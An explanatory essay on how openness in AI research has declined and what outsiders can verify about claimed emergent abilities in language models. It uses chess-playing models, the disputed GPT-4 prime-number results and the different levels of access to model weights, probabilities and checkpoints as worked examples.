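# Open and Closed Science in AI Research, and What Can Be Verified About Emergent Abilities

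## Open science and how AI research became less open

Open science is the practice of publishing research with enough detail and materials for outsiders to examine and repeat it. In artificial intelligence, those materials include the trained model, its training data and code, and a record of how the model changed during training. In the late 2010s, leading laboratories still gave away some of their most important models. Most of the strongest systems today are commercial products whose developers publish test results but keep much of the rest private. This change matters for claims about *emergent* abilities, which are roughly abilities that appear in a model even though smaller models lacked them or nobody set out to teach them. Such claims are partly about how a system was developed, which outsiders seldom get to see.

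### What openness is for

The classic account of why scientists share their work is *The Normative Structure of Science*, by the American sociologist Robert Merton (1942). Merton took the goal of science to be "the extension of certified knowledge" and described four norms to which scientists hold one another. Universalism means judging a claim by impersonal criteria, regardless of who makes it. "Communism", which Merton put in quotation marks, means common ownership of findings, so a discoverer earns recognition but no right to control the discovery. Disinterestedness is a feature of the institution more than of the person, since scientists have various motives but the profession punishes those who let their interests distort their results. Organised scepticism means suspending judgement until one has scrutinised the evidence and the logic.

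Merton describes secrecy as the direct opposite of the second norm. His example is Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century natural philosopher who left important discoveries unpublished. Cavendish gained nothing by this secrecy, and people still disapprove of it.

Fraud seemed rare in science, but Merton saw no good evidence that scientists are more honest than other people. He thought it more likely that they behave well because other experts can and do check their results. He added that the incentives change when scientists deal mainly with a lay public, which cannot tell sound claims from spurious ones, and when qualified colleagues can no longer hold them to account. Even if its staff are honest, a company announcing a new model to customers and investors is in a similar situation.

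These norms are ideals, and later sociologists argued that working scientists also follow opposing norms, including secrecy. Merton saw that the ideals conflicted with commerce, and cited an 1897 American court ruling that an inventor may keep an invention from the public altogether. So a company that conceals its methods is not necessarily breaking any rule, but other researchers lack the means to check its claims.

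The two main ways to check a result are reproduction and replication. *Reproduction* repeats a study with the same model and method to see whether the same result appears. *Replication* tests the same claim with a new model, new data or a new method. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) see much of the most striking evidence about commercial AI models as a return to the kind of anecdote that early students of animal behaviour relied on, because other groups cannot access the systems to repeat the work. They note that many of those early anecdotes may have been flukes, and that psychology responded by insisting on controlled conditions that any laboratory could set up.

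Earlier AI research was not very open either, however. *Opening up ChatGPT* (Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse, 2023) cites an earlier survey by Odd Erik Gundersen and Sigbjørn Kjensmo of 400 AI papers. About a third of the papers shared their test data, 8% shared their source code, and only one shared its training, validation and test data along with its results. Much of this lack of sharing came from carelessness or habit, and a determined reader could often rebuild the experiment. But almost no one can afford to rebuild a model that costs millions of dollars to train, so researchers now depend far more on what the developer chooses to release.

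### What a language model is

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard definition of a language model as a system that computes a probability distribution over possible next words. Given "The capital of France is", the model assigns a probability to every *token* (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and "Paris" gets a high probability if training has gone well. To produce a text, software picks a token from the distribution, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

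The numbers that determine these probabilities are the model's *parameters*, also called weights. Large models have many billions of them, and they start out essentially random. In *pretraining*, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. The usual measure of error, the *loss*, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token, which is about 0.69 for a probability of 50% and about 0.11 for 90%. Developers save copies of the parameters, called *checkpoints*, during training.

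*Post-training* comes next and turns a text predictor into a model that answers questions and follows instructions. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare or rate the model's answers and the developer adjusts the parameters to favour the kind they preferred. Post-training can also target particular skills, such as writing code. An ability may therefore come from the pretraining text, from post-training, or from both, which complicates any claim about its origin.

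Researchers measure abilities with *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of tasks with fixed scoring. A score is much less informative if the questions, or close variants of them, were in the training data, a problem called *contamination*. Millière and Buckner point out that the usual checks look for matching strings of text, so they easily miss paraphrased test questions.

The form of release determines how much of this an outsider can inspect. People can use a *closed model* only through a company's website or *API*, a programming interface that sends inputs to the company's computers and returns outputs. The company keeps the weights and training data private. An *open-weight model* has weights that anyone can download and run, but its training data is usually not released. A *fully open model* comes with its weights, training data, training code and intermediate checkpoints.

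### From BERT to GPT-4

Google researchers introduced BERT in October 2018 and released its code and weights. Unlike the chatbots that followed, BERT learned by filling in words that the researchers had blanked out of text from English Wikipedia and a collection of books. Anyone with a modest computer could download and examine it, and so many academics did that the study of language models' inner workings got the nickname "BERTology". Michaelov and colleagues describe BERT as primarily a scientific artefact, in contrast to products such as ChatGPT and Gemini.

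The first well-known departure from openness came in February 2019, when OpenAI, then best known as a research laboratory, announced GPT-2. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, but OpenAI released only the smallest, citing the danger of misuse. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model's weights in November, but never released the training text.

In 2020, OpenAI published a paper describing GPT-3 but did not release the model's weights. The paper gave the number of parameters (175 billion), the architecture and the mixture of data sources. Outsiders had to apply for access to the model through an API. This access was generous by later standards. Michaelov and colleagues note that users of the original GPT-3 could query the language model directly, without the hidden instructions, filters and search tools that are part of current products, and could obtain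 the probabilities it assigned to words they chose.

Research on a hosted model depends on the company keeping that model available. OpenAI has retired the original GPT-3 models, so nobody can now repeat the studies that used them. In March 2023, it gave users only three days' notice that it was ending API support for Codex, a model for writing code. Liesenfeld and colleagues counted at least 100 research papers whose reproducibility this undermined.

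That same month OpenAI released GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) briefly describes how the company made it. GPT-4 is a Transformer, the standard design for language models since about 2018. OpenAI pretrained it to predict the next token on public and licensed data, then fine-tuned it with human feedback. Citing competition and safety, OpenAI declined to give the model's size or further details of its architecture, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method. It promised to share more with selected third parties who could advise it on what to publish.

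Liesenfeld and colleagues called the GPT-4 report mostly "cherry-picked examples" and complained that it gave more space to crediting staff for communications and legal advice than to technical matters. The charge of cherry-picking is too strong, since the report also includes results on many examinations and benchmarks. But they were right about the lack of technical detail. Someone with enough money could have attempted something similar to GPT-3 after reading its paper, but would have had to guess at nearly every decision if working from the GPT-4 report.

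### The open line

Other groups were more open during the same years. In 2022 the BigScience workshop, a collaboration of hundreds of researchers centred on the company Hugging Face, released BLOOM, a model about the size of GPT-3. Liesenfeld and colleagues describe its training data as 1.6 terabytes of text and code from almost 500 documented datasets, in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages.

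BLOOM showed that outsiders could build a very large model in public. EleutherAI, a non-profit group, released Pythia in 2023 specifically so that researchers could study how abilities develop. The models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI presented the training data to every size in the same order and published 154 checkpoints for each, so researchers can compare a small model with a large one at the same point in training, or follow one model from start to finish. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle released OLMo in 2024 with its data, code and checkpoints. Michaelov and colleagues call Pythia, OLMo and Hugging Face's SmolLM the most open models in existence.

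Most of these models are small compared with the commercial leaders. The open models that compete near the top are open-weight rather than fully open. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined in August 2026 came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, asks for in AI. It also reports that at the start of September, the four highest-ranked models on one widely used capability index were closed and the next four were open. Researchers can therefore get the weights of a model only slightly behind the leaders, but if they want to know what a model was trained on, they have to accept a weaker one.

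### How much companies disclose now

The most systematic measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have compiled since 2023. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that serves as the base for many products. The newest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. One indicator is whether the company discloses the size of its training data. Two researchers scored every item independently, and the companies could then contest the result.

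The average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the index's history. The top group, made up of IBM and two smaller firms that also sell mainly to businesses, Writer and AI21 Labs, averaged 78. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36. Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15. The totals cover many matters with little bearing on research, such as terms of use, so the table shows scores in four more relevant areas. Each score is the percentage of available points that a selected company earned for its 2025 flagship model. Most of these models have since been replaced.

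| Company and model | Release | Sources of data | Properties of data | Computing power | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | Open-weight | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| DeepSeek, R1 | Open-weight | 17 | 20 | 44 | 50 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Open-weight | 33 | 20 | 22 | 50 |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | Open-weight | 17 | 20 | 11 | 50 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | Closed | 33 | 0 | 11 | 25 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | Closed | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
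| OpenAI, o3 | Closed | 8 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| xAI, Grok 3 | Closed | 0 | 0 | 11 | 25 |
| Average of all 13 | | 31 | 15 | 26 | 40 |

The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. Part of the drop in 2025 comes from changes to the index. The team made several indicators stricter that year, and of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only 9 stayed the same. Companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before, and companies that write their own reports tend to score higher. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025, and Meta, whose score fell from 60 to 31, issued no technical report for Llama 4.

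Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) warns against treating open weights as a sign of general transparency. The table shows that DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba let anyone download their models but revealed little about the training data. Only IBM described its training data well enough for outsiders to replicate it.

The figures on testing matter most for claims about abilities. Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of their models' abilities, but only two, AI21 Labs and IBM, released the code and prompts needed to rerun them. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers could not learn from the company how many of the questions a high-scoring model had already been trained on.

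Suppose a company announces that its newest model can do something no earlier model could, that nobody directly trained it to do so, and that the ability appeared suddenly or unexpectedly. Each of these three claims needs different evidence, and the company may hold nearly all of it. What can someone outside the company check?

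## What "emergent" means and what evidence each meaning needs

The company would probably call its new ability "emergent". Researchers use that word in several senses, and an ability can fit one of them while failing another. Rogers and Luccioni (2024), in *Position*, found four definitions in papers on large language models:

1. A property that a model shows although nobody explicitly trained it to.
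2. A property that a model learned from its pretraining data.
3. A property that smaller models lack and larger models have.
4. A property that appears sharply as models grow, at a size nobody could have predicted.

The first two definitions nearly contradict each other, and the meaning of the first depends on how "explicitly" is read. Rogers and Luccioni therefore split the first definition in two. It could mean that the model had no training data for the ability, or that the developers did not know the model was learning it.

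Chess is a useful test case because players have long recorded their games as text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", so a language model can learn the game by predicting the next move in these records. In September 2023 OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which played chess well. Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, pointed out that until that week, every strong chess model had been designed specifically for playing games. Chatbots have improved since. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, had several chatbots play 32 games each against purpose-built chess programs. They rated Gemini-3.1-Pro at 2201 and GPT-5.6-Sol at 2071 on the scale used by the website Lichess, where the median grandmaster has 2730.

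So chatbots can play chess, and fairly well. Is the ability emergent?

### Where the ability came from

Chess ability is emergent by the second definition, at least for GPT-4. In an appendix to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games, all from players rated 1800 or higher. Rogers and Luccioni object that this definition describes any successful training, and that "learned" would be a better word. Finding chess games in the data also doesn't alone show that the model learned from them. The direct test is to train a similar model without the games and see whether it plays worse.

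If "emergent" means that the model had no training data for the ability, the same disclosure rules out GPT-4's chess ability. An ability that meets this standard, because nothing in the model's training taught it, is an *untrained ability*.

Playing well in a chess game that wasn't in the training data is not enough to qualify. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) trained two small models on 16 million Lichess games without telling them the rules. The larger one made legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of its games against the weakest setting of Stockfish, a leading chess program. Karvonen had the training data and could check for copying. In a sample of 100 games, each differed from every training game by the tenth turn. The model was not replaying games from its training data, but it still learned its skill from chess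 games.

To confirm an untrained ability, someone has to show that nothing in the training data could have taught it. Rogers and Luccioni (2024) doubted that anyone had a method for this, even with access to the data. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, avoided this problem by controlling the training data. They trained chess models only on games without checks (attacks on the king that the player must answer immediately). They then replayed the whole training stream through a chess program and found no position with a check.

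They then tested these models on the first check in unseen games. The models ranked the move actually played highest among the legal replies in 65–68% of games, against 68–71% for models trained on ordinary games. A harder test used pairs of positions with the same two candidate moves, where the move that was legal on one board was illegal on the other. A model whose ranking did not depend on the board would have scored zero. The largest check-free model ranked the legal move higher on both boards in 78% of pairs, compared with 93–97% for models trained on ordinary games.

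So the models had learned a good deal about answering checks without seeing any. This ability counts as untrained if only direct examples count as training for it, but much less clearly if related examples count too. Games without checks still teach related lessons, because the rules forbid moves that expose a player's own king. In a second set-up, Marosi and Antal left checks in the text but did not train the models to predict the replies, and estimated how much the models learned about replying from everything else. The estimate fell by 63% when they also stopped training on positions where a move could expose the king. Dropping other positions at random reduced it by at most 33%.

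### Whether the developers knew

In the other sense, an ability is emergent if the developers were unaware of it, even if the training data was full of examples. Rogers and Luccioni comment that under this definition, training a model would be "a very expensive method to discover what data exists on the Web". Their example is ChatGPT, which at the time played plausible but often illegal chess moves. They thought this was to be expected, given how many game records are online.

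GPT-4 probably fails this test as well. Someone at OpenAI set a minimum rating for the chess games, so the developers knew that the model was learning from them. They may still have been surprised by how well it played. Carlini was surprised by the earlier model, but he was an outsider, so his surprise is little evidence of what the developers expected.

The evidence needed here is a dated record of what the developers expected before they tested the model, along with their reasons for choosing the data. Such forecasts are possible. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes forecasting competitions run by the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt. In 2021, researchers badly underestimated how well language models would do on certain tests by 2022. Their forecasts for 2023 were much more accurate.

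### Absent in small models, present in large ones

The third definition comes from Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They plotted performance against training computation and looked for tasks on which models did no better than chance up to some threshold and much better beyond it. This is *emergence with scale*, and it is still the usual meaning in the field. For example, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines emergent abilities as abilities that appear suddenly past a threshold of size or computation, though it also reports the dispute over whether the suddenness is real.

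CSET points out that the original one-sentence definition requires only that an ability be absent in small models and present in large ones. It leaves out suddenness and unpredictability, although Wei and colleagues clearly had both in mind. Taken literally, the definition would also cover abilities that grow gradually. CSET compares this to a professional basketball player, who can do many things they could not do at age five.

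Wei and colleagues sorted 210 tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests contributed by many researchers. Two involve chess. One tests whether a model can track the board through a list of moves. Performance rose smoothly with size, so they did not count it as emergent, though it might qualify under the literal wording of the definition. The other asks for a move that gives checkmate at once. No model beat chance, so they did not count this as emergent either, but they listed such tasks as candidates for future emergence.

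It can be hard to judge whether an ability is emergent even when outsiders know the training data. *Galactica* (2022) describes a science model whose training data included 19,426 chess games, and reports accuracy on the checkmate task at five sizes: 0.54% at 125 million parameters, 0.43% at 1.3 billion, 1.77% at 6.7 billion, 1.29% at 30 billion and 3.03% at 120 billion. The largest model did best, but a typical chess position has some thirty or forty legal moves, so picking one at random would do about as well.

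A chatbot rated above 2000 can presumably find most checkmates in one move, so this ability appeared sometime between 2022 and 2026. But in those years developers changed the training data and post-training as well as model size, and the newer models work through a problem at length before answering. To attribute the ability to scale, researchers need a family of models that differ in size and as little else as possible.

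Researchers also need to be sure that the small models really lack the ability. Willison (2024), a programmer and blogger, summarised chess experiments by another blogger, Dynomight. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which continues a text, suggested good moves, but the results were much worse when the same problem was posed as a chat. Dynomight got GPT-4o to play almost as well as the older model by giving it three examples and having it repeat all the previous moves before choosing the next. Someone who had tried only the plain chat version could easily have concluded that GPT-4o was bad at chess, so a fair test of a small model has to include this kind of help.

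The fourth definition also requires the change to be sharp and unpredictable. Showing that it is sharp requires testing many model sizes, since with only two or three, any improvement can look like a jump. Karvonen's smaller model won 46% of its games and the larger one 64%, which could fit either a steady or a sudden improvement. It also requires a score that gives partial credit, because all-or-nothing scoring can produce jumps by itself, as the computer scientist Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023. Showing that the change is unpredictable requires that someone tried to predict the result and failed.

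Checkpoints show whether an ability arrived suddenly during the training of one model, which can happen even if larger models are only gradually better than smaller ones. Marosi and Antal saved dozens of checkpoints per run and found at least one aspect of chess learning quite predictable. They used models of up to 431 million parameters to predict how far withholding most replies to check during training would set back models of 1.28 and 3 billion parameters. They also needed the larger models' normal learning curves, so they did not predict the skill itself from small models alone.

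### A new organisation inside the model

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) argues that all of these definitions miss what scientists usually mean by emergence. In the study of complex systems, a property is emergent when it allows a new and simpler description of the whole, one that predicts the system's behaviour without tracking its parts. The property does not have to appear suddenly. For example, an engineer can use bulk quantities such as mass and pressure to predict how water flows, without knowing the position and momentum of each molecule.

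They list five conditions and say that the term typically applies when at least some of them hold:

- **Scaling:** adding more components of the same kind produces a new internal organisation with a simple description.
- **Criticality:** the system changes rapidly into a new organisation, as water does when it freezes.
- **Compression:** the system forms compact internal representations and uses them.
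- **Novel bases:** it finds a small "alphabet" of building blocks from which it can encode many different things.
- **Generalisation:** what it acquires on one task lets it solve different ones.

Emergence is harder to establish in language models than in water. Krakauer and colleagues call emergence in physics and chemistry "knowledge-out", because simple parts following simple rules produce complex behaviour. A quartz crystal, for example, generates a voltage when squeezed, although no single atom does this and nobody designed the crystal to do it. Brains, economies and language models are "knowledge-in" systems, which take in large amounts of structured information from a complex environment. Training adjusts each of a model's parameters individually, so complex behaviour may only reflect the complexity of the training text. A sudden gain in ability is also weak evidence of emergence,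 because a computer program may do nothing useful until the programmer adds the last piece, and nobody would call that emergent.

They conclude that outward behaviour is not enough to show emergence in a knowledge-in system, so researchers have to look inside it. A chess model belongs in this group because it learns from millions of human games. Researchers would therefore need to check whether it has formed a compact representation of the board and uses it to choose moves.

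Karvonen's experiment provides some of this evidence. Karvonen trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, to identify what was on each of the 64 squares. The probes were right 99.6% of the time for the larger model, compared with 74.7% for an untrained network of the same design. Karvonen then erased a piece from the model's internal representation without changing the written game. This raised the share of the model's moves that would be legal on a board without that piece from 40.5% to 92%, so the model had evidently been using the representation to choose its moves.

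This small model arguably meets Krakauer and colleagues' standard for emergence through compression. They were more cautious about an earlier model that played the board game Othello, partly because another study described its board representation as a "bag of heuristics", meaning a large collection of separate rules of thumb. The same could be true of the chess model. Results from a 50-million-parameter model trained only on chess also don't show what happens inside a commercial chatbot.

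Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence, by which they mean solving a wide range of problems with a few compact, adaptable ideas. Calculators have long beaten people at arithmetic without being intelligent in this sense, and strong chess play would likewise show at most a capability.

They identify several assumptions behind the more common claims about sudden or untrained abilities. These claims assume that the ability is new and general, that it doesn't rely on memorised training data, that simpler models lack it, and that it is unexpected given the data and the model's size. They write, "None of these assumptions has been conclusively verified". Marosi and Antal have since made progress on the training data assumption, but only for narrow skills in models they trained themselves.

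### The evidence for each meaning

| Meaning of "emergent" | Does a chatbot's chess qualify? | Evidence that would confirm it | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from pretraining data | Yes, for GPT-4 | Relevant training data, and a weaker ability in a model trained without it | An equally strong ability without that data |
| No training data for it | No, for GPT-4 | A full search of the training data that finds nothing relevant, or a model trained without such data | Relevant examples in the data |
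| Developers unaware of it | Probably not, for GPT-4 | Dated forecasts that left the ability out | Forecasts that included it, or data chosen to teach it |
| Absent in small models, present in large ones | Unsettled | A family of models that differ only in size, each tested with several kinds of prompt | A small model that succeeds with suitable help |
| Sharp and unpredictable | Nobody has shown it | Many sizes, scores with partial credit and a failed forecast | A gradual curve or a successful forecast |
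| New internal organisation | Unknown for chatbots, plausible for Karvonen's model | Internal states that form a compact representation and change behaviour when edited | Behaviour that comes from memorised cases or many unconnected rules |

A recorded game in which a chatbot beats a strong player would be an *existence proof*, a single demonstration that some system can do the task. It would not show why or how reliably the system can do it, so it would not settle whether the ability is emergent in any of the table's senses.

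### Do these definitions ask too much?

The philosopher Havlík (2025) argues in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that the definitions are partial views of one phenomenon rather than rivals. In this phenomenon, which occurs throughout nature, many simple units interact and the whole gains properties that none of them has. He calls the scale definition "too phenomenological" because it describes the shape of a graph and ignores what happens inside the network. If companies had only ever built very large models, nobody could say that smaller models lacked an ability, but the large models would still have acquired it.

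Havlík also holds that nobody can work out a network's abilities from the behaviour of its individual neurons, and that the only way to find out what it will be able to do is to train it. On this view, a chatbot's ability to play chess is emergent whatever was in its training data, so nobody needs to search trillions of words for chess games to establish that. CSET makes a similar point about the complex-systems sense of the word, in which emergence is "the rule, not the exception" in deep learning. Programmers write the learning procedure and find out afterwards what the network has learned.

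Havlík is right that the scale definition doesn't address causes, and the general sense of emergence is legitimate. But if every ability of every neural network is emergent, a company that calls its model's chess emergent tells readers only that the model plays chess. Readers are likely to take the word to mean that nobody taught the model to play or that nobody expected it to, and the GPT-4 example shows that both assumptions could be wrong.

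His point about neurons is weaker against Krakauer and colleagues, who ask for a higher-level description that works without neuron-level detail, such as Karvonen's board representation. They don't ask for chess to be derived from individual neurons.

The practical complaint is harder to answer. Proving that a leading model's training data contains nothing relevant to an ability may be impossible, even for the company that owns the data. The company can still report what the model does and leave open where the ability came from. Some other evidence is easier to produce. To support a claim that an ability surprised it, a company only needs to have written down beforehand what it expected the model to be able to do.

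## Degrees of access and the conclusions each supports

A written forecast can show what a company expected of its model, but evidence about the ability itself has to come from the model. Outsiders can gather more of that evidence when they have more access. From lowest to highest, the levels of access are a chat window, an API, an API that also returns probabilities, downloadable weights, weights with training data and checkpoints, and repeated training runs.

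### The chat window

Anyone with an account can paste a chess position into a chatbot and ask for a move. A good move shows that the whole product can produce one, but it is weak evidence about the language model inside. The company may add hidden instructions to the user's message, search the web, draw on the user's earlier chats, pass the question to another program or filter the answer. Outsiders can't tell which component produced the behaviour, which Michaelov and colleagues call the *credit assignment problem*. They cite a 2023 experiment by Timo Schick and others, in which access to a calculator improved a language model's arithmetic. Someone who saw only the answers might have thought the model itself had improved.

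OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO". *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded by secretly adding words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. The pictures became more varied, but the bias in the underlying model remained.

Chat users also can't be sure they are all testing the same system. OpenAI changes ChatGPT regularly, doesn't always give everyone the new version at once, and in the past didn't always announce the changes.

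### The API

An API lets researchers send a model thousands of questions automatically and measure how often it succeeds. Many APIs also offer dated versions of a model, called *snapshots*, and some control over how randomly the software picks tokens.

Snapshots matter because companies often change a model while keeping its name, which Michaelov and colleagues call the *versioning problem*. When they wrote, GPT-4o had three versions, and the default version could change with each release. They knew of no company that lets users specify an exact version, commits to keeping old versions available and gives trustworthy assurances about both. Even with a fixed version, the same question can get different answers on different days, and the API may still include hidden extra components.

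### The prime number test

A dispute over GPT-4 shows how much outsiders can learn from an API, and how easily they can misread the results. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In one test, they asked the models 500 questions such as whether 17077 is prime, and told them to think step by step. From March to June, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and its average answer shrank from 821 characters to about 4. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* recounts that some news reports declared ChatGPT was becoming stupider.

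In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) noticed that all 500 numbers were prime. The right answer was always "yes", so a model could get full marks without doing any arithmetic. They gave the same four snapshots 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. To rule out shortcuts such as checking the last digit, they used products of two primes and excluded any with a factor below 30. The March version of GPT-4 called nearly all of these prime too, while the June version called nearly every number composite. GPT-3.5 had switched in the opposite direction.

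The first test was misleading because it contained only primes. Suppose a model answers "prime" with probability *p*, whatever the number is, and a fraction *q* of the test numbers are prime. Its expected accuracy is *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). In the original test *q* was 1, so expected accuracy was *p*, and a model that switched from usually answering "prime" to usually answering "composite" could fall from 97.6% to 2.4%. With equal numbers of primes and composites, *q* is 0.5 and expected accuracy is 50% for every value of *p*.

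Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's *capability* from its *behaviour*. They argue that a chatbot gets its capabilities from pretraining, which is too expensive to repeat, while its behaviour changes through regular, much cheaper fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can bring out a capability or suppress it. In this case, they thought GPT-4 had little ability to test for primes in the first place. When asked whether 19997 is prime, the March version listed the primes up to 139 and stated that none of them divides it, without doing any of the divisions.

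Chen and colleagues later revised their paper, and the March model did slightly better in the new version. It correctly said that 16450 and 9175 are not prime, since they are divisible by 2 and 5 respectively, but it wrongly said that 4323 is not divisible by 3. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with such small factors, so their test could not have detected this modest skill.

The revision also added a task that is harder to pass by guessing, in which the models had to count the "happy" numbers in short intervals. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 is happy because it gives 1 + 9 = 10, and 10 gives 1 + 0 = 1. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June. About a third of the intervals contained exactly one happy number, so a model that always answered "one" would have done almost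 as well as the June version.

The June version may still have had this ability, although the result looks more like a loss. When Chen and colleagues asked the same questions without the instruction to think step by step, the March version scored 27.0% and the June version 32.0%. So the March version had been good at this task only when it wrote out its working, and the June version had mostly stopped doing that when asked. Narayanan and Kapoor saw the same change in the prime test. A different prompt might have led the June version to write out its working again.

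On programming problems, GPT-4 received a lower score although its code had improved. Chen and colleagues first counted an answer as correct only if it ran exactly as the model wrote it. By that measure, GPT-4's score fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. When they removed the marks, the June version scored 70%, compared with 52% for the earlier version.

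The same mistake can make an ability seem to appear. Narayanan and Kapoor's tests on composite numbers suggest that GPT-3.5 had mostly switched from one habitual answer to the other when its accuracy rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. Someone could have cited that rise as evidence that the ability to recognise primes had suddenly emerged.

Nobody outside OpenAI could establish why the models changed. Kapoor speculated to Scientific American that developers had fine-tuned GPT-4 on fewer primes and more composites after March, but he would have needed the fine-tuning data to test this. OpenAI declined to comment on the study.

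### When a company withdraws a model

Narayanan and Kapoor could correct the first result because OpenAI still offered the snapshots. Today nobody can repeat the tests through OpenAI's standard API. The two GPT-3.5 snapshots are no longer available. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of retired models, records that the company shut down the March version of GPT-4 on 26 March 2026 and set 23 October 2026 as the last day for the June version. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, the model whose chess playing surprised Carlini, was due to shut down on 28 September.

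OpenAI also plans to shut down the newer models GPT-5 and o3 on 11 December 2026, sixteen months after the date of the GPT-5 snapshot. It promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but on 14 October it gave three months' notice for GPT-4.1 and the last versions of GPT-4o.

In 2023, for example, OpenAI discontinued Codex and recommended GPT-3.5 as a replacement. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* explains that if a researcher reran an old Codex experiment on GPT-3.5 and got a different result, they couldn't tell whether the original paper was wrong or the models simply differed. After complaints, OpenAI let researchers apply for continued access to Codex, but it chose who got access and offered it only "for a limited period of time".

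A paper can depend on a closed model even when it is about something else. *The benefits of open-source AI* (Blankvoort, 2026) points out that many researchers now use closed models to grade other models' answers. If the company retires the grader, nobody can reproduce the grades, even if the model that wrote the answers is still available.

### Output probabilities

An ordinary API returns the text the software picked but not the probabilities behind it. Much of what the model has learned never appears in that text. Michaelov and colleagues call this the *information restriction problem*.

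One of their examples is about a camper named Marissa who forgot her pillow and filled an old sweater with something to use instead. "Leaves" would be an odd choice but would work, while "water" would not. Suppose a model gives "leaves" a probability of 0.2% and "water" 0.01%. It would almost never write either word, so a researcher could not compare them by reading its text. With access to the probabilities, the researcher could see that the model gives "leaves" twenty times the probability of "water". Marosi and Antal's chess experiments also relied on this kind of access, because they compared how the model ranked particular moves.

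Researchers could instead ask the model which word makes more sense, but this also tests whether the model can answer questions about language, which favours large and heavily fine-tuned models. A small model might consistently assign higher probability to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones and still fail a quiz on grammar. A researcher who used only the quiz could wrongly conclude that grammatical ability emerges with scale.

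A model's stated confidence is also unreliable. A doctor might want to know the probability of the second most likely diagnosis as well as the first. A chatbot will give a figure if asked, but the figure may not match the probabilities the model computed.

Some APIs return probabilities for the text the model produced, but Michaelov and colleagues knew of no closed model since GPT-3 and AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1 that gives the probability of any word the researcher chooses.

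### Downloadable weights

Researchers who have a model's weights can keep their own copy, which no company can change or take away. They can run the model without hidden instructions, filters or search tools, and read the probability it assigns to every possible next token. This removes most of the obstacles to finding out what the model can do.

Access to the weights also lets researchers examine and change the model's internal activity. Karvonen erased a chess piece from a model's representation of the board and saw the model's moves change, an experiment that would be impossible through an API. Researchers can also fine-tune the model to see whether a little extra training brings out a hidden ability. Some companies have offered fine-tuning as a paid service, but OpenAI will stop accepting new jobs on its self-serve version on 6 January 2027.

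Two people with the same weights can get different results if they run them differently. *LensLapse* (Okada, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) compared ways of storing a 70-million-parameter Pythia model. With one common format, which rounds each weight to 8 bits, the model's top prediction matched the full-precision model's only 52% of the time. With a 16-bit format, it matched every time, provided that the computer still did the calculations at full precision. Researchers therefore have to report their software and settings as well as the model's name.

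Large models also need expensive hardware, but there are some cheaper options. For example, the National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States gives researchers free access to the internal states of widely used open-weight models.

Michaelov and colleagues summarise which research goals each kind of model can serve:

| Research goal | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
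|---|---|---|
| Existence proof | Yes | Yes |
| Producing a solution that people can check | Yes | Yes |
| Measuring what a model does | Only in principle, with stable versions | Yes |
| Comparing models | Only in principle, with stable versions and known components | Yes |
| Explaining behaviour from outputs | Only in principle, with stable versions, known components and fuller outputs | Yes |
| Explaining behaviour from internal mechanisms | No | Sometimes, but may also require training data or code |

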